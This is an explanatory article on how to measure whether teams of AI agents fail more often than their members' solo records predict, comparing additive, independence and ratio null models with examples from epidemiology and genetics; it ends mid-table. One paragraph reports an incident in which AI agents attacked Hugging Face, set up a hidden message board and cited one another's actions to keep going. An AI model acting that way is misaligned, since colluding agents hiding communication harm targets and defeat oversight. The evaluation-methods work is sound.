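# Measuring whether teams of AI agents fail more than their members predict

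## The comparison at issue and why its answer depends on the scale

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and feeds the results back to it. Organisations now combine agents into teams, where one agent may plan a job, another carry it out and a third check the result. Any two or more agents whose outputs jointly determine a result count as a team, whether or not they exchange messages. The failure rate of an agent or team is the share of runs in which a stated bad outcome occurs, such as code failing its tests or a customer's data leaking.

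Most tests still examine agents one at a time, and evaluators often warn that the results may not hold for teams. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In one of their hypothetical cases, a forecasting agent in a supply chain misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books the trucks. Only the forecasting agent makes a mistake of its own, and the others build on it. A follow-up by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), extends the concern to agents that belong to different organisations.

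The warning is correct as a matter of logic. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group. One such group is enough to prove this, without any statistics. If the members never fail alone, a single team failure exceeds what their records predict.

But real agents also fail in some share of runs when they work alone, so the warning becomes a claim about failure rates. Suppose a team of two fails in 18% of its runs. To judge whether that is higher than expected, we need a null model, which is a rule that uses each agent's results from working alone to predict how often the team would fail if working together had no extra effect.

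Incidents do not supply a null prediction. In August 2026 Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concluded that the safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over to groups. One of the cases was a cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which had set up a hidden message board and cited one another's actions as a reason to continue. Anderson thinks that the group made matters worse, but also that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The null prediction for this case is the number of agents that would have attacked without the board, and the public record does not contain it.

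### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Studies of agent teams report several numbers that a reader could take for the answer, and they answer different questions.

One comparison measures the joint effect of swapping two agents within a team. The experimenter keeps the team's structure fixed and changes which model fills each role. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, did this with teams of a planner, which breaks a task into steps, and an executor, which carries them out. They ran all 16 pairings of four commercial models on five benchmarks. The results can show whether two weak members together do more damage than their separate effects suggest, but every rate comes from a complete team, so no agent was tested alone.

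Another comparison uses solo tests to predict the team's failure rate from its members' own results, then compares the prediction with the team's actual rate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends this as a way to separate the effect of assembling the team from the effect of its components. However, an agent tested alone seldom does the job it does in the team. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which the planner can read the full requirements but cannot edit anything, the executor can edit but sees only a summary, and a verifier passes or rejects the work. The solo agent has all of these permissions. When the same model filled every role, the full team's average score over 155 tasks was half a point above the solo agent's, a difference that chance could explain. Kim and colleagues also ran all 27 assignments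 of three models to the three roles. Those runs measure the effect of swapping members, and neither that effect nor the solo comparison can be calculated from the other.

The remaining quantity is the joint failure rate, the share of tasks on which every agent in a set fails. It matters when agents work in parallel as backups for one another, so that harm gets through only if all of them miss it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of three agents doing triage, whose joint error rate was 3.53 times what independent errors would give. This ratio compares the team with a team of independent agents, not with its own members. If each of three agents failed on 10% of tasks, independence would predict that all three fail on 0.1%, and 3.53 times that is about 0.35%. The set would still be far safer than any one member, but much less safe than if the agents'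 errors were independent. Reid and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model can fail on the same inputs without any contact.

### The two-by-two design

The swapping experiment is the easiest of these to reason about, and a small invented case will serve to show how it works. A team has a planner and a coder. Each can run on a standard model or on a cheaper one, which gives four possible teams:

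| | Standard coder | Cheaper coder |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard planner** | 2% | 8% |
| **Cheaper planner** | 6% | 18% |

A factorial design runs every combination of the levels of two or more factors, and each combination is called a cell. Here the two factors are the planner's model and the coder's model, and each model is either standard or cheaper, so the design is 2×2 with four cells. The entry in each cell is a failure rate, written p00 when both models are standard, p10 when only the planner's is cheaper, p01 when only the coder's is cheaper, and p11 when both are cheaper.

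A factor's main effect is the change it makes, averaged over the levels of the other factor. Using the cheaper planner raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points with a standard coder (from 2% to 6%) and by 10 points with a cheaper coder (from 8% to 18%), so its main effect is 7 points. Using the cheaper coder raises the rate by 6 points with a standard planner and by 12 with a cheaper planner, so its main effect is 9 points.

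The averages hide the fact that each saving costs more when the other has already been made. To capture this, subtract the planner's effect beside a standard coder from its effect beside a cheaper one:

(p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00) = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

This is the interaction contrast, which in the example is 18 − 6 − 8 + 2 = 6 percentage points. Starting from the coder's two effects gives the same figure, 12 − 6 = 6, so the contrast is a property of the pair and can't be attributed to either agent alone. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same expression for patients who receive two treatments, only one of them, or neither.

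The prediction for the last cell has to start from the separate effects, each measured while the other factor stays at its reference level, which gives 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. Adding the two main effects to the starting rate instead gives 2 + 7 + 9 = 18. This matches the last cell exactly, but it would do so for any four numbers, because the main effects are averages that already contain p11 and always sum to p11 − p00. They therefore can't be used to test for interaction. Jiang and colleagues use these same averages, under the name of Shapley values, to find out which role limits a team, and they suit that purpose well.

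*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the correct version to a single model. The experiment varies the format, persona and urgency of a prompt at three levels each, which gives 27 cells, and its null model adds the three separate effects to the baseline. The study measures performance, whereas the planner-and-coder example measures failure, so here a negative remainder means that the combination did worse than the null model predicts. The study calls this "super-additive degradation". It also describes the remainder as a three-way interaction, which is slightly inaccurate because the remainder also includes the interactions between each pair of factors.

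### Epistasis

Geneticists have worked on this problem for about a century under another name. Epistasis is interaction between mutations or genes: the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The word first described a mutation that masks the effect of variation elsewhere in the genome, and its use later widened to any such dependence. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, define the pairwise case by measuring a trait y in four organisms or proteins: the unmutated form, each single mutant and the double mutant. Epistasis is then

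(y11 − y10) − (y01 − y00)

This matches the interaction contrast term for term, with each mutation corresponding to the substitution of a cheaper model, the trait to a failure rate, and the unmutated form to the standard team.

Fully describing how three mutations interact takes eight measurements, and Poelwijk and colleagues note that a three-way interaction can exist even when no pair interacts. Both points carry over to teams of agents along with the formula. If an evaluator swaps the members of a three-agent team two at a time and finds no interaction, one could still appear when all three are swapped.

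They also insist on stating the null hypothesis first. Epistasis is a departure from independence, so independence has to be defined before epistasis can be measured. Physics sometimes provides the definition. When two proteins bind, independent mutations add their effects on the free energy of binding, which varies with the logarithm of the measured affinity, so the logarithm is the right scale. Most traits have no such theory to determine the scale, and neither do the failure rates of agent teams.

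### Four predictions for the same team

The scale is the form in which we express failure before adding up effects, such as the failure rate itself or its logarithm. The contrast of 6 points depends on using the rate itself. Other common scales each give a different prediction for the team with two cheaper models.

| Null model | Calculation | Predicted failure rate | Observed rate of 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
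| Differences add | 6 + 8 − 2 | 12.0% | 6.0 points too high |
| Independent causes combine | 1 − (0.94 × 0.92 ÷ 0.98) | 11.8% | 6.2 points too high |
| Ratios multiply | 6 × 8 ÷ 2 | 24.0% | 6.0 points too low |
| Log-odds add | odds of 0.0638 × 0.0870 ÷ 0.0204 = 0.272 | 21.4% | 3.4 points too low |

If differences add, the cheaper planner raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points and the cheaper coder raises it by 6, whichever agents they work with. The rule of independent causes treats each downgrade as a separate, additional way for a run to fail. The cheaper planner cuts the success rate from 98% to 94%, the cheaper coder cuts it from 98% to 92%, and the two proportional cuts apply one after the other. If ratios multiply, the cheaper planner triples the failure rate and the cheaper coder quadruples it, so the two together should multiply it by twelve. Logistic regression, a standard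 method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds effects in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, which here gives odds of 0.272, or a failure rate of 21.4%.

So one evaluator can correctly report that two cheap agents are worse together than their separate records predict, while another correctly reports from the same four numbers that they are better. Even the instruction to multiply is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether to use failure rates or success rates. *Dual functional genomics reveals a broad and convergent landscape of asciminib resistance*, a study of resistance to a leukaemia drug, predicts the result for a double mutant by multiplying the two single-mutant results and dividing by the unmutated one. For the planner and coder, that formula predicts 24.0% failure when applied to their failure rates,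 but 88.2% success, or 11.8% failure, when applied to their success rates.

A line of algebra shows why the disagreement is so hard to escape. The prediction from ratios exceeds the prediction from differences by

(p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) ÷ p00

which here is 0.04 × 0.06 ÷ 0.02, or 12 points. The gap closes only if one of the two changes has no effect at all. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, draw the consequence: if both factors affect the outcome, there must be interaction on some scale, and to announce that there is one conveys little beyond the fact that both factors matter. The division by p00 is awkward for safety work in particular, because the gap widens as the reference team gets safer. Had the standard team failed in 0.5% of runs, with the same 4 and 6 points on top, adding differences would predict 10.5% and multiplying ratios 58.5%.

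The pattern is familiar from epidemiology. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer in which the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Adding the risk differences predicts about 1.5% for the last group and multiplying the risk ratios predicts about 5.8%, so the observed risk is higher than the additive prediction and lower than the multiplicative one. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a Swedish study in *Interpretation of Interaction* (2007) that gave risks relative to people with neither exposure. The relative risk for both exposures together was 43.1, compared with 30.9 if differences add and 221.3 if ratios multiply. The excess over 30.9 was within the range of chance, but the shortfall from 221.3 was not. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that these data can be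 described as additive effects or as a negative interaction on the ratio scale, and that the biological knowledge needed to choose between the two descriptions is rarely available.

Agent data behave no better. On a benchmark of clinical record-keeping, Jiang and colleagues found that a team with the stronger of two models in both roles failed on 10.0% of tasks. A weaker planner raised this to 20.0%, a weaker executor to 13.3%, and the two together to 26.7%. Adding differences predicts 23.3%, which leaves an excess of 3.4 points. Multiplying ratios predicts 26.6%, which leaves nothing to explain. (The uncertainty on each of the four rates is about 3 points either way, so the excess may be noise in any case.)

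Some results hold whichever null model is used. With the same two models on a software-repair benchmark, the corresponding rates were 32.0%, 48.0%, 45.3% and 79.8%. All four null models predict a failure rate between 58% and 68% for the weakest team, which failed 79.8% of the time.

### Five views of the right comparison

Many epidemiologists measure the excess as a difference in failure rates, because differences convert directly into numbers of people harmed. By that measure, the cheap planner and coder fail 6 points more often than expected. Other researchers compare the team with agents that fail independently, which gives almost the same answer in this example but not in others. Some geneticists estimate the scale from the data before they test for any interaction. A stricter approach, with roots in psychology, is to count only interactions that no order-preserving change of scale can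 remove. By that standard, the planner and coder's four rates show no interaction. Many recent studies of agents compare the whole team with a single agent on the same task instead of using the four cells.

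## Counting the excess as a difference in failure rates

If every failed run costs an operator about the same amount, the expected loss is that amount multiplied by the expected number of failures. A difference in failure rates therefore converts directly into an extra cost per run, but a ratio doesn't, because its effect depends on the starting rate. Tripling the failure rate adds two failures per 100,000 runs if the rate starts at one in 100,000, and 20,000 if it starts at 10%.

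Epidemiologists worked out this argument for disease. In *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence in epidemiology*, Pearce and Greenland (2022) find it in two 1980 papers, by Rothman, Greenland and Walker and by Saracci. Both papers commented on debates of the 1970s, including a 1979 contribution by Blot and Day. They distinguished "public health interaction" from statistical interaction, which is only a term in a model. Two exposures have a public health interaction if their combined risk difference is not the sum of their separate risk differences, provided that the harm or benefit of a decision is measured by the number of cases it causes or prevents. In *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that advocates of the additive scale recommend it for such decisions whatever the underlying disease process.

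VanderWeele and Knol use an invented example to show how ratios can mislead. A drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% among people without a certain gene variant, and from 4% to 9% among carriers. The ratio is higher for non-carriers (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people if given to non-carriers and five if given to carriers. In their real example, oral contraceptives multiply the risk of blood clots by roughly the same factor in people with and without factor V Leiden, a mutation that makes clots about seven times as likely. There is no interaction on the ratio scale, but the contraceptives cause about seven times as many extra clots per person among carriers.

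The interaction contrast matters when people choose the agents separately. Suppose one department approves a cheaper planner and another approves a cheaper coder, each after testing it beside a standard agent. The contrast measures the failures that neither department allowed for, which for the planner and coder described earlier is 600 in every 10,000 runs. An operator who has already measured the complete team's failure rate doesn't need the contrast to decide whether to deploy the team.

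Counting the excess as a difference also affects what to repair. Pearce and Greenland imagine 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, of whom 35 develop lung cancer. Without the smoking there would be 5 cases, without the asbestos 10, and without either 1. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases and removing asbestos prevents 25. These add up to 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred, because 21 cases need both exposures and removing either one prevents them. In the same way, an operator can eliminate the excess failures of a pair of agents by fixing whichever agent is easier to fix.

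### What a positive contrast proves

Rothman and colleagues also had a causal reason for adding differences. If each task responds in a fixed way to two downgrades, and a downgrade never rescues a task that would otherwise fail, the interaction contrast equals the share of tasks that fail only under both downgrades, minus the share for which either one alone is enough to cause failure. A positive contrast therefore proves that some failures needed both. Greenland (1993) gives this result for disease in *Basic Problems in Interaction Assessment*.

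A contrast of zero doesn't prove that no failure needed the combination. Pearce and Greenland describe two people, one who falls ill after either exposure and one who falls ill only after both. The risk is 50% with either exposure alone and 100% with both, so the risk differences add exactly, even though one of the two illnesses needed both exposures. Agents complicate the argument further because the same team can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

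Even epidemiologists recommend the additive scale more often than they use it. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and colleagues, 2023) quotes the 2007 STROBE statement, a guideline for reporting observational studies, which described a consensus in favour of the additive scale. Yet a 2009 review cited by VanderWeele and Knol found that only one of 75 studies in leading journals reported an additive measure, although 61% had looked for some kind of interaction. VanderWeele and Knol attribute this to convenience, since standard software for logistic regression prints the ratio measure automatically.

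### The contrast and its standard error

Observed failure rates vary by chance, so the contrast calculated from them is an estimate. If the runs are independent, its standard error is

SE = √[p11(1 − p11)/n11 + p10(1 − p10)/n10 + p01(1 − p01)/n01 + p00(1 − p00)/n00]

where each n is the number of runs in that cell. The uncertainties of all four cells add up, even though two of the rates enter the contrast with a minus sign. With 500 runs per cell, the planner and coder's contrast of 6 points has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points.

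Benchmark runs are seldom independent, because all four teams usually attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same hard ones. An evaluator can account for this by calculating the contrast for each task, then taking the mean across tasks and its standard error.

### When only relative risks are known

Some studies report only how many times likelier the outcome is in each group than in the reference group. Dividing the interaction contrast by the reference rate p00 gives a version for such data, the relative excess risk due to interaction:

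RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1

Here RR11 is p11/p00, and the other relative risks follow the same pattern. RERI is positive, negative or zero exactly when the contrast is, but its size depends on the reference rate. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which the risks for men are 2% with neither exposure, 3% with either and 6% with both, and the risks for women are 1%, 2% and 5%. The contrast is 2 points for both sexes, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, only because women have a lower risk with neither exposure.

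Odds ratios can stand in for relative risks only when the outcome is rare in every cell. Kalilani and Atashili (2006), in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, warn that this substitution can cause errors that depend partly on how common the outcome is. Agents often fail too frequently for the substitution to be safe. If four teams fail in 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of runs, the differences in failure rate add exactly and RERI is zero, but the same formula applied to odds ratios gives 1.67.

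### Asbestos and smoking

Berrington de González and Cox discuss Swedish data from *Low-Dose Exposure to Asbestos and Lung Cancer* (Gustavsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2002), which compared 1,038 men with lung cancer in Stockholm County to 2,359 men drawn from the same population. Berrington de González and Cox call the study prospective, but it started from existing cases. RERI is meant for designs like this one, which yield relative risks but no absolute rates.

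| Exposure | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | reference |
| Smoking only | 21.7 | 14.3 to 32.6 |
| Asbestos only | 10.2 | 2.5 to 41.2 |
| Both | 43.1 | 20.1 to 88.6 |

RERI is 43.1 − 21.7 − 10.2 + 1 = 12.2, so the excess over the additive prediction of 30.9 is 12.2 times the background risk. This would mean about 12 extra cases per 1,000 men with both exposures if the background risk were 1 in 1,000, and about one if it were 1 in 10,000.

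Gustavsson and colleagues asked whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. Since the excess was not statistically significant, Berrington de González and Cox conclude that smoking adds about the same absolute risk whether or not a man has worked with asbestos, and that special help is therefore unnecessary.

A non-significant result is too weak to support that conclusion. Taken at face value, the relative risks imply that smoking adds 20.7 times the background risk for men without asbestos exposure and 32.9 times for men with it, which is 59% more. In their summary, Gustavsson and colleagues estimated the joint effect at 1.15 times the additive prediction, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.72, so the data were compatible with both additivity and a large excess.

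Larger studies have since found the excess. Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues, including Gustavsson (2017), in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, combined 14 studies with 16,901 cases and found a more than additive joint effect in men. The meta-analysis *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* also found a more than additive effect, with little evidence of interaction on the ratio scale. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a 1979 study of American insulation workers with relative risks of 10.85 for smoking, 5.17 for asbestos and about 53 for both. Multiplication predicts 56, so there is almost no interaction on the ratio scale, yet RERI is 38. By the public-health argument, helping asbestos workers to stop smoking therefore deserves priority.

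The same mistake is easy to make with agents. An evaluator who finds no significant contrast should report the confidence interval and check whether it includes an excess that the operator couldn't tolerate.

### Factorial analysis of variance

The traditional test for interaction in a factorial experiment is analysis of variance, or ANOVA. Suppose that y is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The linear model is

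y = μ + αi + βj + γij + error

where μ is the overall mean, αi is the effect of level i of one factor, βj is the effect of level j of the other, and γij is whatever remains in that cell. The null hypothesis is that every γ is zero. Wang, Elston and Zhu (2010), in *The Meaning of Interaction*, express this as a rule for tables of any size: pick four cells at the corners of a rectangle, and the two diagonals must have the same sum.

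The F statistic divides the variation that the γ terms explain, per degree of freedom, by the variation among runs within cells. A large F is evidence of interaction. A 2×2 design has one degree of freedom for interaction, and F is the square of the ratio of the contrast to its standard error. The 16 planner-and-executor pairings of Jiang and colleagues, with four models in each role, would have nine degrees of freedom. A significant F would show that some pairings depart from additivity, but not which ones.

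ANOVA assumes that the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable in every cell. Yes-or-no outcomes violate the last two assumptions. Each run is scored 0 or 1, so the errors are not normally distributed, although this matters little once each cell contains many failures and many successes. The unequal variance is a bigger problem. At a failure rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.020 when p is 2% and 0.148 when p is 18%.

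If every cell of a 2×2 design has the same number of runs, the unequal variances do almost no harm, because ANOVA averages them and gets practically the same standard error as the formula above. If the cells have different numbers of runs, ANOVA's standard error can be too small. Suppose an evaluator runs three of the planner-and-coder teams 1,000 times each and the team with two cheaper models only 100 times. ANOVA gives the contrast of 6 points a standard error of 2.6, which makes it significant at the 5% level. The correct standard error is 4.0, so the contrast could easily be due to chance.

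Unequal cell sizes can also distort the γ terms. Some analyses weight each cell by its number of observations when they define the main effects. Wang and colleagues apply disproportionate weights of this kind to a table with no interaction and obtain nonzero interaction terms. Calculating the contrast directly from the four failure rates avoids the problem.

### Robust standard errors and the bootstrap

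Linear regression keeps the additive scale without assuming equal variances. The evaluator fits

P(failure) = a0 + a1G + a2E + a3GE

by ordinary least squares, where G is 1 if the planner is the cheaper model, E is 1 if the coder is, and both are otherwise 0. The coefficient a3 is the interaction contrast, however many runs each cell has. Robust standard errors replace the single average variance with one that follows the spread of the data, and in this 2×2 model they reproduce the formula for independent runs. A clustered version allows for repeated tasks by treating all the runs on a task as one unit.

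When the model includes other variables, such as a score for task difficulty, its predicted failure rates can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. VanderWeele and Knol note that linear risk models often fail to converge for this reason when software fits them by maximum likelihood. Least squares still gives an answer, but the impossible predictions are a sign that the straight line fits badly. In such cases, Whitcomb and Naimi suggest fitting a ratio model and calculating RERI from its results.

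The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, and recalculating the contrast each time. All the runs on a task stay together. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The method is particularly useful for RERI, because its estimates are skewed and a symmetric interval fits them poorly. VanderWeele and Knol say that resampling can be more accurate in small samples but usually makes little difference in large ones.

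Neither remedy works when a cell contains no failures. If the standard team succeeds in all 100 of its runs, every bootstrap sample also contains 100 successes, and the robust formula gives that cell a variance of zero. But a team with a true failure rate of 3% would succeed in all 100 runs about one time in twenty. RERI can't be calculated, because it divides by the reference rate. In *Relative excess risk due to interaction*, Nie, Chu and colleagues add a small correction to the counts before resampling sparse data, but their method assumes that no cell is empty.

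### Floors and ceilings

Failure rates can't go below 0 or above 100%, but additive predictions can. Suppose that a team fails on 70% of a hard benchmark, 88% with a weaker planner and 85% with a weaker coder. The additive prediction for a team with both downgrades is 103%. Even if that team fails every task, the contrast is −3 points, so the downgrades seem to partly cancel out, and the ceiling can completely hide a harmful interaction.

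Because a failure rate can't fall below zero, adding effects creates the opposite illusion when the changes are improvements. Suppose a team fails in 10% of runs, a reviewing agent alone cuts this to 3%, and tighter permissions alone cut it to 2%. Adding the two reductions predicts a rate of −5% with both. If each safeguard removes the same proportion of failures with or without the other, the actual rate with both is 0.6%, and the contrast is +5.6 points. An evaluator could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the safeguards interfere with each other.

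A defender of the additive scale can reply that this contrast is still the right number for making a decision. The tighter permissions prevent 800 failures in 10,000 runs by themselves but only 240 once the reviewer is in place, and an operator deciding whether to pay for both needs to know that. On this view, the mistake is to treat the contrast as evidence about how the safeguards work. The reply is convincing for floor effects but less helpful for ceiling effects, where the remedy is to test on tasks that the teams don't already fail most of the time.

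A harder objection to using differences comes from malaria research. *Etramp5 as a useful serological marker in children* assessed a mass drug campaign by comparing changes in the share of children who had various antibodies. When those changes were measured as differences, the only significant effect was on the antibody that had been most common at the start. The paper disputes that absolute differences are best for public health, because they become less useful as rates fall and because programmes to eliminate a disease also serve public health.

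The additive argument applies only when total harm is proportional to the number of cases. That condition fails when the goal is elimination, and it also fails for some agent failures. If a single leak of a secret does all the damage, the expected loss depends on the chance of at least one leak. Over 10,000 independent runs, a leak is almost certain whether the rate per run is 1% or 0.1%, so the difference of 0.9 percentage points barely changes the expected loss.

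### Applying the excess to other tasks

An excess measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. If the relative risks stay the same while the reference failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, an excess of 6 percentage points shrinks to 0.6. Spiegelman and VanderWeele (2017) report in *Evaluating public health interventions* that ratio models often fit health data without interaction terms. In those cases, they say, additive models will often need such terms, and the absolute effects won't carry over to populations with a different mix of risks. They add that absolute effects are still often the most important ones for decisions.

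Some evidence suggests that ratios are more stable. VanderWeele and Knol cite a survey of 125 meta-analyses in which results differed detectably between studies in 47% of cases when expressed as risk differences and in 35% when expressed as odds ratios. They caution that the gap may reflect a difference in the tests' power to detect variation on the two scales.

In a later paper in the series *Evaluating public health interventions*, Spiegelman, Khudyakov and colleagues (2018) address cases where the ratio model fits better. They propose estimating relative risks, then converting them into absolute effects for the population in which the decision will apply. For agents, suppose the relative risks are 3 for a cheaper planner, 4 for a cheaper coder and 9 for both, so RERI is 3. If 80% of the deployed team's tasks have a reference failure rate of 1% and the other 20% have a rate of 5%, the average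 reference rate is 1.8% and the expected excess is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 percentage points.

This partly abandons the additive view, because the prediction is now calculated from ratios and only the result is expressed as a difference. It also works only while failures are fairly rare. On tasks where the standard team fails 15% of the time, a ninefold increase would give an impossible failure rate of 135%. For tasks that hard, an evaluator has to run all four teams on the work they will actually do.

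## Comparing the team with agents that fail independently

Adding differences can give a team a predicted failure rate of 103%. Probability theory has a rule for combining the failure rates of agents tested alone that never gives a rate above 100%. Two failures are independent if one occurring doesn't change the chance of the other, and the chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. If agents don't affect one another, and nothing else makes them fail on the same runs, their individual failure rates determine the team's failure rate, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a scale.

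Real models often fail on the same tasks without any contact with one another. So if a team's results differ from the prediction for independent agents, this shows only that the failures are linked, not that the agents influenced one another.

### Chains, backups and votes

The prediction also depends on how individual failures combine. For example, three agents might fail in 5%, 10% and 20% of runs when they work alone.

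If they form a chain, in which any one failure spoils the result, the team succeeds only when all three succeed. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, so the team fails in 31.6% of runs. The general rule is

P(chain fails) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)

If they are backups for one another, the team fails only when all three fail:

P(backups fail) = p1 × p2 × p3

which here is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.1%. If they vote and the majority decides, the team fails when at least two of them fail:

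P(vote fails) = p1p2 + p1p3 + p2p3 − 2p1p2p3

The last term corrects for double counting, because each of the three products includes the runs in which all three agents fail. The result is 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.020 − 0.002, or 3.3%.

Suppose the voting team fails in exactly 3.3% of its runs, as independence predicts. An evaluator who uses the wrong formula will report an effect that comes entirely from the formula. If they mistake the team for a set of backups, they expect 0.1% and report 33 times as many failures as independence predicts. If they mistake it for a chain, they expect 31.6% and report that teamwork prevents nine in ten failures.

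The right formula can vary between failures of the same team. If three agents review code and any of them can block a release, a dangerous bug gets through only if all three miss it. For missed bugs, then, they are backups, and the formula multiplies their failure rates. But one mistaken objection is enough to block the release, so for false alarms they form a chain, and the formula multiplies their success rates.

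### What happens at a handoff

The chain rule needs a failure rate for each agent, and that rate can change when the agent joins a team. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed. A step is more likely to fail the more text the agent has accumulated. Splitting the task among several agents lets each one start without the earlier text, but every handoff loses some information because the next agent sees only a summary.

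They illustrate the model with a ledger of transactions, using invented but plausible parameters. An agent that starts fresh and processes five transactions fails 6.3% of the time, so the chain rule predicts that four such agents in a row will fail on 1 − 0.937⁴, or about 23%, of 20-transaction ledgers. The full model, which includes the summaries and handoffs, gives 29%.

Whether those 6 points count as an excess depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They are the failures added by connecting the agents, so an evaluator who wants to measure that effect should leave handoffs out of the null model. An evaluator who already knows the effect and wants to find out whether anything else goes wrong should include handoffs.

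Anchan and Sen included them in an experiment on a ledger task. They used single-agent runs to measure the effect of accumulated text, and paired runs, in which an agent either continued or handed over, to measure the handoff loss. From these measurements they predicted the success rates of teams of five-step agents at 20, 50 and 100 steps. The actual rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. This shows that the product rule roughly works for one model on one task, but an error of up to 9 points could hide an excess as large as the planner and coder's 6 points.

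### Bliss independence

Pharmacologists have used the chain rule since the 1930s to decide whether two drugs reinforce each other. They call it Bliss independence, after Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*. An organism that receives two poisons survives only if it survives both, and if the poisons attack different vital systems, the two chances of survival multiply. The expected effect of the combination is therefore

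E(A and B) = EA + EB − EA × EB

where each E is the share of organisms affected. This is the chain rule for two agents, with the brackets multiplied out.

*Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015) compares Bliss independence with two simpler rules, using drugs whose separate effects are 30% and 20%. Under the "highest single agent" rule, the combination's expected effect is that of the stronger drug, 30%. The expected effect is 44% under Bliss independence and 50% if the two effects are added. The observed effect in the paper's example is 65%, which exceeds all three, but an effect of 47% would count as synergy under Bliss independence and as antagonism under addition.

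The formula assumes that untreated organisms are unaffected. Agents fail even in the reference team, so the version for swapped agents divides by the reference success rate, as in the 11.8% prediction for the cheap planner and coder. On the hard benchmark where adding differences predicted 103% failure, this version predicts a success rate of 0.12 × 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 6%, or a failure rate of 94%. A team that fails every task therefore has an excess of 6 points under this version, but a shortfall of 3 points under the additive rule.

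Bliss knew that two poisons acting at separate sites might still not kill independently, so he allowed for an association between an organism's susceptibilities to them. If the organisms most vulnerable to one poison are also the most vulnerable to the other, the weaker poison kills only organisms that the stronger would have killed anyway. A mixture of poisons that kill 30% and 20% on their own then kills 30%, rather than the 44% expected under independence, even though neither poison changes how the other acts.

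Bliss independence can also mislead when both drugs act on the same site. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug that affects 25% of subjects at a dose of 4 and 91% at a dose of 8. If someone splits a dose of 8 equally between two tubes and labels them as different drugs, Bliss independence predicts that the combination will affect 44% of subjects. It actually affects 91%, so the drug appears to have a strong synergy with itself.

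Agents could produce the same illusion. Suppose two tools each add 50 pages of text to an agent's context, and the agent copes well with 50 pages but badly with 100. The two tools together will cause more failures than Bliss independence predicts, but so would two copies of either tool's output. Pharmacologists can avoid this problem with Loewe additivity, a method based on how much of one drug would match the effect of the combination. The method works for pages of text, because their number can be varied like a dose, but not for replacing one model with another, which has no dose to vary.

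### Four definitions of independence in yeast

Yeast geneticists often multiply too. They delete one gene, measure how fast the yeast grows relative to the unmutated strain, do the same for a second gene, and expect a strain missing both genes to grow at the product of the two relative rates. Some studies, including *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for inferring genetic interactions in yeast*, describe this as a model of genetic independence. But growth rates aren't probabilities, so probability theory doesn't justify multiplying them.

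The support for multiplying is mostly empirical. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* reports that the product adequately predicts the average growth of double mutants. But multiplying doesn't suit every trait or every gene. *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk between the cAMP/PKA and the HOG* measured the level of a fluorescent protein in yeast and found that the effects of some deletions added, while others multiplied.

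In *Defining genetic interaction*, Mani, St.Onge and colleagues (2008) compared four definitions that were in use at the time to test how much the choice matters. In the table, Wx and Wy are the growth rates of the two single mutants, and the last column gives the prediction for rates of 0.8 and 0.7.

| Definition | Expected growth of the double mutant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Min | the smaller of Wx and Wy | 0.70 |
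| Product | Wx × Wy | 0.56 |
| Log | log₂[(2^Wx − 1)(2^Wy − 1) + 1] | 0.55 |
| Additive | Wx + Wy − 1 | 0.50 |

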